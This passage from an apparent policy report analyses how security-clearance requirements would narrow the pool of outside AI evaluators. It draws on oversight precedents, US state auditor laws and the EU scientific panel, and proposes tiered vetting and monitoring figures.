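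The appeals court in Washington heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's in May 2026. A government lawyer told the judges that courts could not review a revocation even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The panel sounded sceptical, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court questions Trump's push to punish major law firms* (2026). The court apparently had not ruled by 19 November, when the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, was still discussing what might follow a divided opinion, according to Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*. If the government wins, an evaluator who loses a clearance for criticising it will be able to appeal only through the government's own process.

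### Cleared people who challenged the state

Several countries have cleared outsiders to check secret work, and some of them have openly opposed their governments. So the state's power to exclude critics doesn't prove that the people it clears will be timid.

**The US surveillance court** rules on government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists, usually in secret and without an opposing lawyer. A 2015 statute requires it to keep a list of at least five outside advisers eligible for clearances, and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. In 2015 an adviser, Amy Jeffress, argued that the FBI was unlawfully searching intercepted messages for information about Americans, but the judge approved the programme. When advisers contested the FBI's rules again in 2018, another judge found that the rules violated both federal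 surveillance law and the Constitution. A higher court upheld the main statutory finding in 2019, and the FBI had to start recording which of its searches concerned Americans.

The advisers lost once and won once, and the court later found that FBI staff had kept making improper searches. The court, not the agencies whose requests they oppose, selects the advisers, but the executive branch still controls their clearances. Congress amended the scheme in 2024, and civil liberties groups complained that the change limited advisers to the issues the court put to them.

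**The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** has five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. In January 2014 it reported on a programme in which the National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Three members concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The other two thought it was lawful.

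This report was persuasive in large part because the board's members had clearances. Officials had claimed that the agency's surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases. After receiving classified briefings, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. An uncleared critic could not have checked the officials' claim. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, a month after an appeals court also found it unlawful.

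But the programme became public only because Edward Snowden leaked it. Judges with full access had repeatedly approved it for seven years. The board began its review only after the leak, so its success is good evidence that cleared people will criticise a programme already under public debate, but much weaker evidence that they would be the first to raise the alarm.

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. That left one member and no quorum. Felten and another member sued, and a judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold within weeks. Trump used his power over appointments and didn't need to change anyone's clearance. Abolishing clearances would remove only one of several ways a state can get a compliant overseer.

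**British special advocates** are barristers with high-level vetting who represent people in hearings that those people and their own lawyers cannot attend. The Attorney General appoints them, although the government is the other party. Once an advocate has seen the secret evidence, she can't normally discuss the case with the person she represents. Advocates have still won cases. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld the release of a Libyan detainee and praised their part in the case. That year Ian Macdonald, one of the most senior advocates, resigned because he thought his role gave false legitimacy to detention without trial.

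In 2011, 57 of the 69 advocates told the government that secret hearings were inherently unfair and opposed its plan to extend them to ordinary civil cases. Parliament extended them two years later. This is strong evidence that vetted people remain willing to criticise the state, and that ministers can ignore them when they do.

**Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP)** is made up of members of both houses who hold Top Secret clearances and are bound to secrecy for life. The Prime Minister recommends the members, receives their reports first, and can have secret passages removed. In June 2024 the committee called the government's slow response to foreign interference a serious failure. It also said, without naming them, that some politicians had knowingly helped foreign states. In January 2025 a judge who led a public inquiry concluded that the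 committee had overstated some of its findings about politicians, and that she had seen no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. Readers couldn't check who was right because the underlying intelligence was secret.

Pierre Poilievre, then leader of the opposition, refused to get the clearance he needed to read the full report, saying it would restrict what he could say. The leaders of three other opposition parties accepted clearances and read it. Elizabeth May then publicly described the report as reassuring and Jagmeet Singh described it as alarming, so their clearances didn't stop them from speaking about it. But a rule that only cleared people could comment would have excluded Poilievre, the government's most powerful opponent, because he chose not to be cleared.

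In all four cases, cleared people challenged the state, and in the two American cases they helped change its conduct. The sample is biased because the public cannot see the objections that cleared people kept to themselves. These overseers were also mostly lawyers and politicians with other careers to return to, so they had less to lose than a researcher would whose employer depends on classified contracts.

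### Washington, the evaluators and Anthropic

The pool of outside evaluators may already be narrowing somewhat without any clearance requirement. RUSI observes that they have begun "leaning their work towards national-security ecosystems", partly to develop their methods alongside the government institutes. It names no evaluator and gives no figures, so the extent of the shift is unclear. The shift may have an innocent explanation, since the institutes have money, staff and classified knowledge of weapons that evaluators need. But an evaluator that comes to depend on the institutes will find it harder to criticise their tests.

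The government's relations with Anthropic in 2026 complicate the second step of the argument. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in California held that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration, according to Penton (2026), in *Law360's Legal Lions Of The Week*. Between the designation and that ruling, the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks.

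Here a lab and the state were quarrelling, whereas critics of clearances have a close alliance in mind. A state-aligned pool could harm a lab in this position, because officials angry with Anthropic could clear evaluators likely to be harsh with it. In June Trump said the company was no longer a national security threat. If the same officials controlled who could evaluate it, readers of a report written in May would have to ask whether the evaluators' severity was partly due to the quarrel.

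The original worry fits other labs better. RUSI notes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet during the dispute and sought their own deals with the national security establishment. It adds that Trump and other officials have favoured government stakes in AI companies, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. If that happened, the government would be granting clearances to the overseers of a company it partly owned. This problem doesn't arise with banks and nuclear plants, because their regulators have no financial stake in them.

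No one seems to have reported a case in which US officials refused or revoked an AI evaluator's clearance because of her opinions. Few evaluators are likely to need a clearance yet, so we can infer little from the absence of cases.

### How many people would be left

Nobody has counted AI evaluators. If a few dozen organisations do this work, 300 people is a reasonable starting figure (30 organisations with ten evaluators each). Multiplying that figure by the share who pass each stage gives a rough estimate of how many could do work that requires a US clearance.

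| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as US citizens | 30% | 50% | 70% | Low figure measured, but for a different group; others assumed |
| Willing to hold a clearance | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumed |
| Sponsored by an agency or contractor | 25% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| Cleared in time | 20% | 80% | 90% | Middle figure measured across federal jobs; high figure based on past refusal rates; low figure assumed |
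| **People left, of 300** | **2** | **36** | **136** | |

The 30% is what remains after subtracting CSET's figure of 70% for foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers. It is probably too low for American evaluators, but the field also includes people in London. The middle figure for timing is the 80% of federal workers who start early, often without classified access. The high figure assumes that officials vet everyone in advance and refuse about one in ten, which is roughly the upper end of the old refusal rates at most intelligence agencies.

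A range from two to 136 is too wide to support a precise conclusion. The next table shows which assumption changes the answer most by varying one share at a time and keeping the others at their middle values.

| Share that changes | People left at its low value | People left at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 22 | 50 |
| Willing | 24 | 48 |
| Sponsored | 18 | 65 |
| Cleared in time | 9 | 41 |

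Slow clearance shrinks the pool most, and generous sponsorship enlarges it most. The government controls both. If it sponsored 90% of the eligible and willing people and cleared them in advance, the middle estimate would double from 36 to 73. A small pool would therefore result more from administrative choices than from the citizenship rule, although that rule would still remove 150 of the 300 people.

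Even so, the critics are worried less about the number of people left than about whether those people are independent of the government. The calculation above can't show this because it treats everyone alike. A pool of 36 could be independent, while a pool of 136 could contain no one who has ever criticised the government.

Suppose that 100 of the 300 have publicly criticised the government or a lab close to it. These critics are less willing to hold a clearance (40%, against 70% of the others), and agencies are less willing to sponsor them (25%, against 57%). These figures are all assumptions, chosen to keep the pool at 36. Half of each group are still citizens, and 80% still get through in time. The pool would then contain four critics and 32 others, so critics would fall from a third of the field to a ninth of the pool.

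A team of six drawn at random from the whole field would include no critic about 9% of the time, compared with about 47% for one drawn from the cleared pool. Some reluctance on each side is enough to produce this difference, even if no official rejects anyone.

A team with no one inclined to doubt the official account is more likely to miss flaws in it. Critics aren't automatically better overseers, though, and some would be unfair to the labs.

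### Depending on the state or on the lab

Defenders of clearances can reply that outsiders without clearances are hardly independent either, because they need the lab's permission to enter. A Transluce researcher whom OpenAI rejected could probably appeal only within OpenAI. Someone whose clearance the government revoked as punishment can at least sue under the First Amendment, as Zaid did. The researcher could not bring that claim against OpenAI, because the First Amendment does not restrain private companies.

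A clearance can also protect an overseer's reputation. A lab that wanted to discredit a damaging report could accuse its author of being careless with secrets, but it would have difficulty convincing people if the government trusts the author with Top Secret information. Labs worry about leaks, so some might also show more to a cleared overseer.

This protection lasts only as long as the clearance. Judge Ali found that the public accusations of disloyalty had probably damaged Zaid's reputation and his practice. Neither an evaluator who never held a clearance nor her employer can suffer the same public disgrace.

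Dependence on the government also reaches further than dependence on a lab. If Anthropic stopped admitting METR, METR could still work at OpenAI and could tell the public that Anthropic had shut it out. If the President revoked the clearances of METR's staff, they would lose classified access everywhere at once. Exclusion by a lab is more likely, because a lab can refuse people easily and with little publicity, but exclusion by the government is much harder to work around.

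The reply would be stronger if a clearance replaced the lab's approval, but evaluators would more likely need both, and the smaller pool would make the lab's veto more powerful. If one evaluator in six can read a training run, as in the earlier example of 30 evaluators, the field of 300 has 50 such specialists and the cleared pool of 36 has six. A lab that may refuse ten people could exclude all six cleared specialists, but would leave at least 40 of the 50 in the full field.

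The case for clearing some outsiders is much stronger for work that is secret anyway, such as the National Security Agency's process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. If outsiders refuse clearances on principle, only officials and labs will know whether the measurements are any good. Thirty-six cleared outsiders, four of them critics, could check far more of that process than 300 people reading an unclassified summary. But if officials extended the clearance requirement to a lab's ordinary training logs, they would exclude about 264 people from material that all 300 can lawfully read today with the lab's permission.

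## Building a tiered scheme that keeps the pool wide

A scheme that reserves clearances for classified work can recruit overseers from most of the field, but it still needs rules on who may read a lab's unclassified secrets. Several governments have begun to write such rules, which cover competence and money in some detail but include very little on vetting.

### American auditor laws

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring yearly audits, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already regulate large developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using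 more than 10²⁶ operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of AI models. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have "a financial interest in the other party", and the lab can't make payment depend on the results. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its business partner.

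The act doesn't require vetting, but it lets a lab impose "security protocols" on the auditor, such as on-site reading and limits on taking notes. The list of protocols is open-ended, so a lab could probably add background checks or insist on approving each member of the team. The lab also chooses the auditor. So although auditors have a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, the lab keeps most of its present control over who they are.

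Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The lab chooses what to redact, but must describe and justify what it removes. The report lists everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, which will help outsiders see who was given access.

Two California laws followed on 9 September. One sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's studies of risk at Anthropic probably fall outside it. But California already requires large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an evaluator who checks whether a lab follows its framework might have to register.

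Applicants supply their contact details, certifications, auditing procedures and a description of up to 500 words. They don't have to name their staff or run background checks. The conflict rules are stricter. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, and the auditor can't assign anyone who, as a company employee in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the audited work. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban. This is a loss, because labs can't easily impose one by contract in California.

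The register could also narrow the field through its cost. The agency that will run it expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency recover its costs through fees, so the fee could depend on how many organisations register. If they shared the cost equally, 500 organisations would each pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year, while 30 would each pay $167,000 to $333,000, which a university group could not afford. The true number should be much larger than 30 because the register covers audits of every kind of AI system. Licensed accountants have an easier path, since following their own profession's standards satisfies the law's rules on independence.

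The other law, SB 813, requires the same agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which labs don't have to use. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and is free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation, and must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" among the grounds for doing so.

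Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. One would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a designated body had certified their model, and a later one would have set up a state commission on AI safety, according to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state Senate passed the version with the commission by 31 votes to 7 in January. The final version passed by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

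### The European panel

The European Union has chosen its overseers individually. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel can formally warn the office about a dangerous model, and its members can carry out evaluations for the Commission.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and none of those countries may have more than three. The European Commission's published list has 49 such nationals, from 29 of those 30 countries, and 11 others, including two Americans and a Chinese citizen. The Chinese citizen almost certainly could not get an American clearance.

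The regulation doesn't require a background check for membership. Members sign a confidentiality declaration and publish their interests, along with any relevant interests of close relatives. They must also follow the EU's rules on classified information, which require a clearance from a national authority for all but the lowest level. So the EU has adopted the central idea of a tiered scheme, in which a person can join without a clearance and needs one only for material classified above the lowest level.

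The Commission keeps a good deal of control, however. It appoints and dismisses the members, and when it assigns tasks it may consider "security concerns", which the regulation doesn't define. A member who wants information from a lab needs the support of 20 people, a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. The Commission can also withhold the panel's opinions to protect the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase that an official who disliked a finding could interpret very broadly.

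The independence rule bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Charlotte Stix, a member from Austria, worked at Apollo Research in January, and Apollo now has a team inside OpenAI. The rule covers members' own contracts, not their employers', so a colleague's work at OpenAI wouldn't automatically disqualify her. Disclosing the tie and keeping her off OpenAI cases seems better than dismissing her, because a stricter rule would exclude many of the few people who have seen a lab from the inside.

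Appointing the panel was slow even without clearances. Applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Selection took 260 days, longer than an average Top Secret clearance for an American contractor. The two figures measure different things, because the Commission had to fill 60 places and balance nationality, gender and skill, but selection alone can clearly take most of a year. The regulation has a useful remedy for later vacancies, a reserve list of qualified applicants who didn't get a place.

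### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for the industry in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and 4.

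Higher levels require more sensitive access, so they will probably require more vetting and leave fewer eligible people. A lab can reduce this problem by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, as the paper suggests. The paper also suggests having AI summarise material too secret to share, but this is less convincing for now because METR and Redwood gave poor ratings to the judgement of the AI agents they used at OpenAI.

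The paper also proposes a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The nonprofit would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect audit firms. Government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

The accounting board is independent of the firms it inspects, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that had protected them from dismissal without good cause. The commission removed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair left in 2025 after the commission's new chairman asked her to. An AI body built the same way would protect evaluators from pressure by the labs, but not from pressure by whoever held power in Washington.

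### Designs that keep people in

The checks should depend on the task, as in the earlier schedule of checks by asset. Beyond that, the most useful change would be a single portable check that every lab accepts. An evaluator's identity, career and criminal record are the same at every lab, so they could go into a file that she updates once a year. Her shares, her husband's job and her talks with recruiters matter differently at each lab, so she would declare those again before each assignment.

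A shared check also makes mistakes more harmful. If a lab wrongly rejects a researcher, she loses one assignment, but if a shared vetting body does so, it could end her career as an evaluator. A second vetting body would let anyone who fails at one apply to the other, but it would also give hostile applicants a second chance. Suppose both bodies use the middling check from the earlier example, which wrongly refuses 5% of honest people and catches half of the hostile ones. If their errors are independent and everyone refused by one applies to the other, the two together would wrongly refuse only 0.25% of honest people but catch only a quarter of the hostile ones.

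| Arrangement | Honest people refused, of 300 | Chance of catching a hostile applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One body, no appeal | 15 | 50% |
| Two bodies, and passing either is enough | Fewer than 1 | 25% |
| One body, with an appeal | 3 | 45% |

The second row assumes that the two bodies make unrelated mistakes. The third assumes that an appeal overturns four in five wrongful refusals and one in ten correct ones. Those rates are guesses, but an honest person can often produce the record that clears up a mistake, while a spy would have to forge it. On these figures, an appeal clears most of the wrongly refused people while weakening security much less. California's register offers a weak form of appeal, in which an auditor facing removal gets written notice and a chance to contest it. This protects organisations but not a researcher whom a lab turns away.

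The vetting body needs a structure that neither the labs nor any single government can control. It could be a private nonprofit whose directors serve fixed terms and are chosen by universities, evaluators, labs and a state legislature, with no group choosing a majority. Labs could fund it through a levy based on revenue, so that no single lab could threaten its budget. Governments could send it warnings about a candidate, and it would decide how much weight to give them. However, intelligence agencies may not share much with a body they don't control. A government could also pass a law to override the body's decisions, though it would have to do so publicly.

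Separate authorities should choose the overseers too. Suppose a team has 12 members, and a third of the 300 people in the field are critics of the government or the lab. A single official choosing the whole team could leave out every critic. If three authorities each chose four people and only one avoided critics, the eight chosen by the other two would include at least one critic about 96% of the time, assuming those two chose at random. But nobody would then be responsible for the team's mix of skills, so someone, perhaps the vetting body, would have to publish a list of the skills needed before the authorities choose.

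People without clearances also need some account of what the cleared members find. Every three months, the cleared group should give them an unclassified summary that answers questions both groups agreed on in advance: whether the classified tests measured what the agency claimed, whether the results change any published conclusion, and how many passages the agency deleted. Any cleared member could add a one-line dissent.

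Agreeing on the questions in advance lets the public see when an answer is missing. If the agency hadn't approved the summary after 30 days, the uncleared members could say so publicly. An agency might object that a change from "no" to "yes" would tell a foreign service which model had a dangerous skill. Covering several models in each summary would hide most of that information. An agency could still classify every answer, but the public would know that it had.

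### Twelve overseers at one lab

In this example, an American lab agrees to admit 12 overseers from three organisations, starting on 1 January 2027. The waits in the table are OpenAI's 15-day notice period for subcontractors, an assumed 30 days, and the contractors' average of 243 days for Top Secret clearance.

| | Model tier | Inside tier | Classified tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 5 | 4 |
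| What they see | Unreleased models, through a controlled interface | Logs, training code and staff, using the lab's machines | The same as the model tier, plus classified cyber tests at an agency's offices |
| Checks | Identity, work history, conflicts of interest | The same, plus references, a criminal-record check and a cooling-off period | The same as the model tier, plus a Top Secret clearance |
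| Access begins | 16 January | 31 January | 16 January for models, 1 September for classified tests |
| What they publish | Findings when ready, without agreed secrets | A full report every quarter | An unclassified summary every quarter |

The inside tier follows Charnock and colleagues, who recommend public reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights like those in Anthropic's arrangement with METR. The evaluators should also receive any information they request unless the lab gives them a specific reason for refusing.

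In the first year, the 12 people together spend 255 days waiting for their first access to the lab. If the lab required a Top Secret clearance from all of them, they would wait 2,916 days, or two-thirds of their combined time that year. All 12 would also have to be American citizens, rather than just four. The tiered scheme doesn't speed up the classified work, so no outsider would check the classified tests until September unless the organisations could recruit people who already held clearances.

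Suppose officials revoke the clearances of two of the four outsiders in October, a week after a critical summary. Those two lose their classified work but keep their access to the models, which never depended on a clearance. The other two can still sign the next summary, which records that two colleagues have left and when. If the rules require two signatures, the scheme still works after two revocations but not after three. After a third, the organisations should announce that no outsider is adequately checking the tests, since a replacement might take another eight months. The four should also come from at least two employers, so that one organisation losing its facility clearance doesn't stop them all.

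The officials might have been right, and if one of the two was passing secrets to a foreign service, leaving her with an unreleased model would be reckless. The vetting body could suspend her for ten days while a retired judge with a clearance examined the government's evidence and reported only whether it justified removing her. If the government refused to show the judge anything, she would return to the model tier. Some labs will find that hard to accept, and a lab with government contracts may be pressured to exclude her anyway. The agreement should therefore say that losing a clearance isn't by itself a reason for rejection.

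If the agreement lets the lab refuse two people without explanation, and only three of the five people in the inside tier can analyse training runs, a lab with something to hide would reject two of those three. The third could carry on, but nobody else in the tier could check her work.

A reserve list solves this if the organisations prepare it beforehand. They could have four more people vetted for the inside tier, two of whom can analyse training runs. Those two could start within days, which would bring the number of specialists back to three. The lab has used up its unexplained refusals, so it could block them only by persuading a neutral judge. In general, a team needs as many holders of a rare skill as the work requires, plus one for each refusal the lab is allowed. Here that means four, and the team and its reserve together have five. The reserve requires four extra checks a year,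 plus whatever it costs to keep busy people available.

In the worst case, both happen at once, and the lab rejects the two people who still hold clearances. The scheme then works only if the lab can refuse people access to its own premises and systems but can't block them from tests the agency runs on its own copy of the model. The lab could get around this limit by supplying the model only if it can approve every tester. The agency would have to reject that condition in its own agreement with the lab, and it may not care enough to do so. Outside overseers can't fix that by contract, so legislation would help most here.

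### Signs of failure

An observer could track a few figures to see whether such a scheme was narrowing the pool. The warning levels here are judgements, since no scheme has run long enough to establish any.

| What to count | When to worry | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Days from proposing a name to her first working login | One in ten people waits more than 60 days, or critics wait longer than others | Slow criminal-record searches, especially abroad |
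| Refusals by the lab, including names withdrawn after an objection | More than one in ten, or most of them in one specialism | The evaluator proposes unsuitable people |
| Revoked clearances | Any soon after a critical report | A genuine security finding |
| Share of the team with one nationality, employer or funder | Over half from one country, or over a third from one employer | Few organisations have the skill |
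| Specialist posts with fewer than two people | Any that last longer than a month | A shortage across the whole field |
| Findings that the public never sees | Redactions affect the conclusions of two reports in a row, or a summary misses its deadline | The lab hasn't yet fixed a flaw that attackers could use |

Some of these figures are easy to manipulate. A lab could approve a candidate in two days and then take six weeks to set up her account, so the count of days should end when she can log in. An evaluator who wants to keep a lab's goodwill might withdraw a candidate after a private call from the lab, so the refusal rate has to include withdrawals.

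Figures from one lab also prove very little. If labs have a sound reason to refuse 5% of candidates, a lab with 12 candidates would still refuse at least two of them about 12% of the time. If five such labs together refused at least ten of their 60 candidates, that would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. So somebody has to collect the figures from every lab. California's register would be a natural place for them, but the new law doesn't require auditors to report refusals, delays or empty posts. The state agency can adopt regulations under the law and has until 2029 to open the register, so it could examine whether those powers allow it to collect these figures.

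Unpublished findings are the hardest to count, because only the lab and the evaluator know what they were. Without revealing secrets, an evaluator could publish the number of findings in its full report next to the number in the public version. Under the Illinois law, a lab must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator with a subpoena could later compare it with the public version.
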